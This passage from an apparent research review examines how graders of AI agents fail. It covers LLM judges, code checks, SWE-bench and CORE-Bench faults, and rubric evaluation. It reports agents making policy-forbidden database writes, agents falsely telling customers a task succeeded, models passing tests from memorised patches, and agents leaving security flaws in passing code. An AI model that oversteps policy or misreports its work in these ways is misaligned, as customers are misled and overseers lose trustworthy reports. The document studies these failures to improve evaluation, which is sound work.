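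| Grader | Forbidden writes caught (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| State scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

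The write rule had to catch all 11 forbidden writes, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if people judged the decision wrong *and* the benchmark expected no write. The middle column is a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions, made up of the 11 forbidden writes and 13 cases where the agent failed to make a required write. Most of the others involved an expected write with the wrong content or timing, as when an agent cancels the wrong reservation. The rule misses such errors because it checks only whether a write took place.

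GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge than the two older models, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 trials that people considered fully correct. A team that reviewed every conversation it failed would have to read most of the correct ones.

Some of those 40 verdicts may reflect a different standard rather than poor judgment. Im and the second annotator had agreed to count a trial as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge given the full policy may fail a trial for a skipped check that the annotators were willing to overlook. The judge's written reasons for the 40 verdicts could show how often this happened.

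### Knowing whether a write was expected

Applying the write rule requires knowing whether each task calls for a write. Im took this information from the benchmark's reference actions and suggests that a live service could specify it for each type of request. That would work for questions about baggage allowances, which never call for a write, but not for cancellations, because the policy allows some and forbids others. For cancellations, the company needs code that looks up the fare and the booking date, much like the guard code in the near-miss study.

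A company with such code could also build it into the tool and prevent the forbidden write. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that only some tools have such checks. An airline's cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, and then cancel it even if the policy forbids it. A retail tool that checks whether an order is still pending returns an error if it isn't, and changes nothing.

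This difference may help explain a large gap in Im's results. Without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline trials and 0.8% of retail trials, not counting attempts that ended in an error. Im's explanation is that the airline tasks tempt the agent into forbidden changes more often, and both explanations could be true.

Im also tested safeguards in which a model reviewed each write before it took effect, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In two retail trials that Im traced, the reviewing model rejected legitimate changes because it had received a shortened record. In one of them, the software cut each message off after 800 characters, so the reviewing model did not see the order's status, which came at character 950. The agent never made the change, but the conversation stayed polite and the LLM judge passed the trial.

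### Agents that wrongly report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent fails a task but reports that it has completed it. A customer who is falsely told that a refund is coming has little reason to call again. Of 9,876 public τ²-bench trials by eight models, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent's last message claimed success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

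In the phone-company tasks, 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. The customer there can check the phone, which may expose a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it relies on a single domain with 15 such cases.

Advani identified false successes by searching the last message of each failed trial for phrases such as "has been cancelled", excluding messages that also admitted a problem. A person reviewed 100 of these cases and agreed with 92. The search does not check whether the claimed action took place, so the 616 cases may include some in which the agent did the wrong thing and reported it accurately, such as cancelling a reservation against policy and saying so.

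The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of interpreting text. Its agents write code to operate simulated apps for e-mail, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed trials that had a recorded status. This figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and only two agent designs. Advani left out two other designs that never recorded a failure.

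Five LLM judges did poorly at telling false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. Advani measured this with *AUROC*, the chance that a grader rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64. No judge exceeded 0.64 even when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

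Advani attributes this to judges treating confident language as evidence. Three of the judges rated trials that ended with a claim of success as much more likely to be complete than trials that ended with an admission of failure. But when Advani removed the last message, Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.58 to 0.64, so that message cannot be the whole problem. The judges would also have to detect missing or wrong writes, which is hard in a long trace. All five judges are older models, and Im's results with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that newer ones do better.

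The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld, 0.54, is weaker evidence than it seems. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but showed them only failed trials, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report of failure. The right answer was always "no", and a judge that gave that answer every time with the same confidence would have scored 0.5.

Simple classifiers did better on τ²-bench. They count words and word pairs in a trace and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks that were not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. They take about a millisecond per trial, while a judge call takes about four seconds.

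Advani also reports that reviewing the 10% of trials that a classifier ranked most suspicious would uncover 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because, based on the reported figures, about 45% of its test trials were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even if every flag were correct, flagging a tenth of the judge's trials could catch at most about 22% of the false successes. The classifier still scores higher on AUROC, which does not depend on the share of false successes.

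The classifiers learn the vocabulary of a domain. When Advani trained them on airline trials and tested them on retail trials, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Half of the trials flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. The classifiers can help people choose which conversations to read, but they don't check the database, so a company would still need to look there to learn whether the refund exists.

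### Grading the result or the path

These studies bear on a dispute over whether to grade only the outcome or also the steps that led to it. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn favour grading the steps as well. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on *τ-bench*. They defined violations broadly, to include invented statements to customers, and relied partly on an LLM judge.

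Anthropic's warning about rejecting valid routes applies even to a single extra step. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a rule requires an agent to fetch a product directly from a catalogue, but the agent searches the catalogue first and then fetches the right product. The customer gets a correct description either way. The extra search might be harmless, or it might be expensive or expose data that the agent shouldn't see. *AgentTrustCI* leaves that decision to the process owner, who has to write it into the test.

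The near-miss detector avoids this problem by accepting any lookup that provides the required information before the write. Such a check still cannot replace an outcome check. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work under long policy documents, found that agents often carry out a required check and then act against its result. A trace check that looked only for the lookup would pass these agents, but a database comparison would catch the forbidden write.

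Anthropic's guide combines several graders in a refund example. One confirms that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. An evaluator who reports these verdicts separately can distinguish an agent that skipped the identity check from one that never issued the refund.

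Evaluators can also turn some path failures into outcome failures by changing the task. In the cancellation example, a second version of the task could have the customer lie about the booking date. An agent that looks up the date would refuse, while an agent that takes the customer's word would cancel the reservation and fail the database comparison. The grader would not need a rule about lookups. But evaluators would have to think of the lie and write a variant for each check they care about.

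Some failures don't change the database. An agent that carelessly opens another customer's reservations changes no records, so the final state can still match the reference. An evaluator can find that failure only in the trace or in the system's access logs.

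## Wrong verdicts from code checks in CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified

Besides comparing database states, a program can check an agent's work by comparing a number it produced with a reference, running tests on its software patch, or looking for the right words in an answer it found on a website. Rerunning the evaluation will not reveal a mistake in such a check.

### CORE-Bench's rise from 42% to 95%

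CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research in computer science, social science and medicine. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported problems with the evaluation.

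Anthropic attributes the rise to corrected faults and a less constrained *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The benchmark's team separates the two causes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

| Scaffold | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent (the team's own) | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 95% |

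About two thirds of the rise came from switching the scaffold, not from changes to grading. Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code (42%) than with CORE-Agent (51%), and the team is unsure why the switch helped Opus 4.5 so much.

The remaining third came from nine faulty tasks. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight of them and removed the ninth. The percentages on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 of 44 afterwards. The number of failed tasks therefore fell from ten to two, so one of the nine faulty tasks had presumably passed before the corrections.

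One fault was that checks could reject correctly rounded answers. Anthropic's example is a check that rejected "96.12" because the expected value was "96.124991…". The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With the standard formula, the interval for three runs extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and the check would accept anything from 95.6 to 96.6. If all three gave 96.124991, the standard deviation would be zero, so the check would accept only that number and reject any rounded version of it.

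Other tasks were ambiguous, and the check accepted only one of several valid interpretations. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the team expected. The task the team removed needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works, so no agent could have solved it. Anthropic also mentions tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly.

The team noticed few of these faults when it built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored about 20% and produced few correct answers for the checks to reject. When Opus 4.5 later failed only ten tasks, faults in the benchmark caused eight of the failures. The team doesn't describe a similar search for wrong answers among the 35 passes, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

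### Requirements missing from the task

A check can also enforce a requirement that the task statement omits. Anthropic describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script but did not specify where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent that saved a working script elsewhere would fail.

According to Anthropic, the instructions in some tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, set a score for agents to reach, but the check required them to exceed it. The check penalised Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated target got better results. Such a fault can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores.

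METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing or the scoring program had errors. METR also revised tasks whose checks agents could easily satisfy without doing the task.

### Tests that reject valid patches

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a developer later resolved. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a change to the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set has tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and the other has tests that already pass and should still pass after the patch. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

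OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and filtered out unfair ones. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

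| Fault | Share of 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which cover behaviour outside the issue | 18.8% | The original patch resolved three issues and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

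The `get_annotation` problem is to show Python's type hints in diagrams of a program's structure. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name fails when the tests try to import `get_annotation`, before any diagram is checked. The developer who wrote the original patch wrote these tests to check that patch rather than every possible solution.

OpenAI audited problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 (16.4%) would be faulty. An agent that relied only on the task statement would then struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

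The issues and patches in SWE-bench Verified are public, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some of the original patches from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one problem, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered when the developers had introduced it. An agent that remembers the original patch can therefore pass a narrow test that would reject a solution another agent worked out itself.

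OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That figure may be lower partly because it leaves out tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

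The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests are one possible reason. The engineers considered low test coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

A test is too weak if a wrong patch can pass it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of the software's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it adds it to the project.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

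The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. METR's margins of error do not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches.

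Maintainers rejected patches because they did not resolve the issue, broke other code or were badly written. Patches with either of the first two faults are false passes by any standard, but a working patch that ignores the project's style is a false pass only if the evaluator wants to know whether the code is ready to merge. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in that area.

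METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of rejected patches may differ for current models.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge, while OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject *some* correct patch. A problem can have a narrow test even if every failed patch in a small sample was wrong. One issue in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

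### Vulnerabilities in code that passed its tests

Tests easily miss security flaws because ordinary inputs do not trigger them. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces. One task was to repair code that built a system command from outside input, which allows an attacker to insert their own commands. An agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

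An automatic security scan flagged 252 outputs that had passed the functional checks. The researchers reviewed them by hand and confirmed 170 as vulnerable, including 39 with a relevant but incomplete defence. They sorted the 170 cases into three categories:

- *omission* (82 cases): the agent left out a protection that the task required
- *introduction* (52 cases): the agent added a new vulnerability, such as a password written into the code
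- *inadequacy* (36 cases): the agent attempted a defence that an attacker could get around

A second researcher independently labelled 35 cases. The two raters had a kappa of 0.63 on whether a case was a clear vulnerability, a partial one or a false alarm, and 0.66 on the category. They agreed on the vulnerability label in 28 cases and on both labels in 27. Kappa was still higher for both labels together, at 0.71, because raters are less likely to agree by chance when there are more possible labels.

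The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the traces, but this is not an estimate of how often agents write vulnerable code, because Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more examples of particular patterns and did not review outputs that the scan had passed. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models. Most of the multi-agent cases involved a reviewing agent, which rarely flagged the flaw, so a second agent is not a dependable safeguard, at least with this model.

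### Successful web agents marked as failures

In tests of agents that use websites, false fails can be a larger problem than false passes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of five benchmarks' own rules with labels that six experts gave to 1,302 trials. The rules failed 44.1% of the trials that the experts considered successful. When the rules passed a trial, the experts agreed in 83.8% of cases.

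In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it would fail the reply "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park."

The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, according to the experts, the rules and an LLM judge:

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
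|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules underestimated every agent's success rate, but by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-VL's rate under the rules was 89% of the experts' figure, while Claude's was only 56%. As a result, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, reversing the experts' order.

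Replacing the rules with the judge would not have corrected the ranking, because the judge also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. It overestimated all four agents. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and even the best was wrong on about 30% of the trials it passed. The experts' labels are also imperfect, since a second expert who labelled GPT-4o's WebArena trials agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

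*An Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a newer judge, WebJudge, on the same trials. Using GPT-4o, its estimates of agents' success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the rules. This makes WebJudge the better choice for estimating an agent's success rate, but it doesn't show that WebJudge grades individual trials better, because false passes and false fails can cancel out in a success rate.

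### What it costs to repair a check

Adding a tolerance is often the easiest fix, but it can make the check accept wrong answers. CORE-Bench's program could round the reference to as many decimal places as the agent's answer has, so that "96.12" matches "96.124991". It would then also accept "96" from an agent that made a calculation error, got 96.4 and rounded it. The evaluator can prevent this by asking for two decimal places. A rule that accepts any reply containing "Acadia National Park" would accept the full sentence, but also a reply that lists every park in New England.

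Adding a line to the task statement that specifies a file path or the number of decimal places fixes some faults. Naming `get_annotation` in the issue would make that task fair too, but it would give away part of the solution, and real bug reports rarely include such details. The evaluator could instead rewrite the test to check the finished diagram, which takes more work but lets agents choose their own design.

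Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. Rerunning it regularly would also reveal a dead download link. But a reference solution does not expose narrow tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the reference solution for each problem is the original patch, which passes even the narrow tests. To find such tests, someone has to solve the task without having seen the original patch.

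Evaluators also need wrong solutions that the check must reject. Jarmak argues that a passing score is evidence of ability only if the check rejects incorrect work. In the system-command task, the evaluator could keep the patch with the unsafe call as a test case and add malicious inputs until the check rejects the patch. This is hard because someone has to think of the mistakes. A security scan can suggest some, but about a third of the outputs flagged in the study by Bai and colleagues were false alarms that a person had to rule out.

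Building a benchmark carefully takes a lot of time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a coding benchmark whose graders went through adversarial testing. The company reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. The software maintainers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, so 100 tasks would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

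Evaluators who cannot read every trace can start with the tasks that no trial passes. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is usually broken. This rule misses broken tasks that a model can pass from memory, as GPT-5.2 did, so evaluators can also read the traces when only one model passes. Finding weak tests requires reading passing trials too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much work this can involve. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, flags suspicious ones with programs and by hand, and has several people review them. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

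Repairs also make new scores harder to compare with old ones. METR's main measure is how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. After revising and expanding its tasks, METR recalculated this figure for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new set of tasks and random variation between runs. Evaluators can regrade saved outputs if only the check has changed, but they have to rerun the agents if the task statement has changed.

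## Grading reports and code against rubrics with an LLM judge

A program can check whether a patch passes its tests, but no fixed rule can determine whether a market report covers the main competitors. Evaluators usually give such questions to an LLM judge with a rubric. Judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other in some studies, but in others even the best judge misses about half of the errors that researchers planted.

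### Turning one question into many

An LLM judge that is asked "Is this a good market report?" has to decide what counts as good. A rubric replaces that question with yes-or-no criteria, such as "gives the size of the market in 2025" or "names a source for each growth forecast". The judge checks the criteria one by one, and a program combines the results into a score. If the score is low, a developer can see which criteria the report failed.

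This only works if everyone reads a criterion the same way. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide for teams whose products coding agents use, gives "The code should use proper error handling" as a bad example, because two reviewers could disagree about what is proper. Microsoft's improved version specifies what the code should do when a call to an outside service fails. It is much clearer, but it combines several requirements, so code that meets only some of them is hard to grade. An evaluator could split it into three checks:

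| Check | Passes if | Skipped if |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Every call to an outside service has code that catches errors | The program calls no outside service |
| Network errors | The program retries the call, waiting longer each time | The program calls no outside service |
| Application errors | The calling code receives the original error code | The program calls no outside service |

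Microsoft recommends separate checks of this kind, each with conditions for passing, failing and skipping. Without the option to skip, the judge has to give a verdict even when the code to be checked doesn't exist. Skip conditions should cover only cases where a verdict would be meaningless, because a check that the judge skips too often yields little data.

Rubrics can give more weight to the criteria that matter most. *SLR-Eval* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents review proposals for changes to large software projects. Its rubrics group criteria by topic and give each one a weight from 1 to 3. If a group has criteria with weights of 2, 1 and 3, and the agent meets the first and third, it scores (2 + 3) / 6, or 0.83, for that group. Weighting all criteria equally barely changed the ranking of the 23 agents (the rank correlation was 0.993), so a team with limited time should probably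 spend it on wording the criteria rather than weighting them.

A rubric also can't list every good point an agent might make. The criteria in SLR-Eval come from problems that the projects' maintainers raised in public discussions, and an agent may find a real flaw that the maintainers missed. The benchmark therefore ignores points that match no criterion and deducts marks only for those that contradict one. This avoids penalizing agents for original ideas, but it also lets them add irrelevant or invented criticisms without losing marks, so an evaluator who cares about those needs a separate check.

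### How often judges get a criterion right

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench to test judges on single criteria. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs an agent's work with one criterion and a human label for whether the work meets it. The work is a research report in 1,615 cases, averaging 7,100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and a coding agent's trace in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens.

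The criteria come from four existing benchmarks. The researchers removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to measure it against. They also excluded criteria that combined several independent conditions. The judges therefore worked with carefully selected criteria, and a product team's first-draft rubric would probably be harder to apply.

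Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled every case without seeing the other's labels. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers rechecked every disagreement against the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case.

The researchers tested 18 models. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six models and both groups of people, averaged here over met and unmet criteria:

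| Grader | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |

Gemini had the best score on reports and GPT-5.4 on coding traces. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, came last on both and did little better than guessing, which would score 50%. The best judges did about as well as the internal annotators, though the comparison slightly favours the annotators because the final labels came from them. Developers have released stronger models since the tests in spring 2026.

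A judge that scores 89.4% and errs equally often on met and unmet criteria will give about three wrong verdicts on a 30-item rubric.

The coding scores are less precise than they look, because the agents failed only 145 of the 843 criteria. Roughly 92 criteria concern tool use. If failures are spread evenly, the agents failed only about 16 of those, and a wrong verdict on one of the 16 changes a judge's score in that category by about three percentage points. A gap of that size is not a good reason to choose one judge over another.

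### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues examined incorrect verdicts from leading judges and found two main patterns. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence. In a simplified example from the benchmark, a coding agent is told never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. It refuses to paste a key but cites the rule as its reason. The criterion is that the agent keeps its instructions hidden, yet the judge passes it for refusing to reveal the key. Similarly, the judges in Im's study that missed forbidden database writes passed agents whose conversations looked fine.

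In the second pattern, the judge adds a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for copied code, because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. GPT-5.4 often failed coding agents for not meeting conditions that were optional or had never arisen. Letting the judge skip a criterion might prevent some of those errors.

A judge can also replace the criterion with its own idea of good behaviour. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, on the grounds that the user had written in English.

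Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude made largely different mistakes. Two models' wrong verdicts overlapped, on average, by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding traces. A second model can therefore catch many errors that the first would repeat if rerun.

### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

The researchers also tested common ways of improving a judge or making it cheaper, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. That fifth has only about 170 coding criteria, perhaps 30 of them unmet, so small differences mean little.

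Peng and colleagues compared the default prompt with a strict one, which requires explicit and complete evidence, and a flexible one, which accepts equivalent wording. On coding traces, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence is mixed, because the strict prompt lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models on coding, by 9.2 points. A safer conclusion is that evaluators should test a prompt on the model they plan to use as the judge.

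Checking several criteria in one call saves money. With 30 separate calls, a judge would read an average coding trace 30 times, or about 1.5 million tokens in total. On research reports, putting four criteria in a call changed scores by less than two points, but on coding traces, every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 points with two criteria and 31.3 with four. From its usual score of 84.3%, the larger drop would leave it close to guessing. The evidence in a coding trace is scattered over many tool calls and edits, so the judge has to search a long record for several things at once.

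Taking a majority vote over repeated calls helps only where the judge is usually right. If each call has a probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others, a majority of three is correct with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.8 this gives about 90%, but for *p* = 0.4 it gives 35%, so voting lowers the accuracy of a judge that is usually wrong.

On coding traces, three votes raised scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most models gained little from further votes. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. On 19.8% of the criteria, most of its nine runs were wrong, so the majority vote was wrong too. The researchers suggest starting with three to five votes.

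### Errors that the rubric does not mention

A RuVerBench criterion specifies exactly what the judge should look for. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice errors that nobody has pointed out. They took research agents' traces and reports and had a model insert one error into each, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators checked that each of the 472 edits introduced the intended error and no other major one.

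The judge scored the original and the altered version separately on broad qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy. It succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The table lists the 17 error types and the best detection rate that any of the 14 judges achieved for each group:

| Part of the work | Inserted error | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Summarising results without noticing gaps | 57.5% |
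| Reasoning | Repeating similar searches | 48.3% |
| Reasoning | Ignoring or inventing evidence | 38.0% |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool | 90.9% |
| Tool use | Dropping a condition from a search, entering a wrong value, or getting irrelevant results | 59.7% |
| Tool use | Citing the wrong source or stating a fact found in no source | 51.9% |
| Report | Incomplete coverage or drifting off topic | 43.1% |
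| Report | Unsupported citations, missing evidence or invented facts | 51.8% |
| Report | Poor writing | 50.0% |
| Report | Contradictions or disorder | 65.5% |

No single judge achieved all of these rates. Overall, the best judge detected 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of report errors. The 90.9% detection rate for wrong tool choices comes from only 11 cases, of which GPT-5.4 caught 10. It caught only 20 of the 54 errors involving wrong sources or unsupported facts, which don't necessarily make a report read worse.

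These rates probably understate the judges' ability. A tie counts as a miss, so a judge that gave every version the same score would get 0%, not 50%. Some edits are also so small that a judge could reasonably give the report the same score either way, such as changing "admits" to "admit" in a mathematical explanation. Another small edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different chemical compound, which matters much more to a reader who relies on the report.

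Judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole work. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning errors and from 38.0% to 55.3% for report errors. Part of this gain comes from showing the judge where to look. An evaluator who doesn't know where the error is would have to grade every passage, which takes more work and creates more chances for false alarms. Judging the whole work was better for some problems that develop gradually, such as a report drifting off topic.

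Scores on RuVerBench are much higher partly because it uses a different scoring method, but its criteria are also narrower. To answer "Is this report factually accurate?", the judge has to check every sentence, while "Does the report say that selenate is effective as a leaf fertiliser?" concerns only one claim. Once a team has found a recurring failure by reading traces, it can write a criterion for that failure. People still need to read some outputs in full, because the judge may overlook errors that the rubric doesn't mention.

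### Two tasks where judges agreed with people

*SLR-Eval* had two people independently grade 28 agent responses, which required 852 verdicts on individual criteria. The two people agreed on 89.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. A single verdict from an LLM judge agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.74. The full panel, which runs three models from different companies three times each, agreed with one person on 92.4% of criteria and with the other on 89.7%, slightly more on average than a single verdict did.

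The panel's remaining errors all came from being too strict. Where the two people agreed, the panel matched them on 95.8% of criteria, and on the other 32 it denied credit that both had given. The reported percentages imply that both people gave credit on about 211 criteria, so the panel wrongly rejected about 15% of those. Agents' scores are therefore somewhat too low, but comparisons between agents are more reliable. When the panel compared two agents on the same task, it ranked them in the same order as one person on 12 of 14 tasks and as the other on 11.

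Several features of the task made agreement likely. Three models drafted the criteria, and researchers checked each one against the maintainers' discussion, changing or removing 24% of them. Each criterion covers one point and specifies which near misses earn no credit. The judge reads a list of proposed problems and fixes instead of a long trace, and only has to decide whether an item on the list has the same meaning as the criterion. The maintainers have already done the harder work of deciding what is wrong with the design. High agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a judge could assess a software design without their conclusions.

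In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement on a security task. Agents investigate copies of ten hacked computers, report what the attacker did and propose repairs. A rubric with 280 checkpoints awards up to three points for finding and explaining a problem and up to two for the repair plan. One security expert graded ten agents' attempts on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The average difference between the expert's scores and the judges' was 0.15 points, and the weighted kappa was 0.94.

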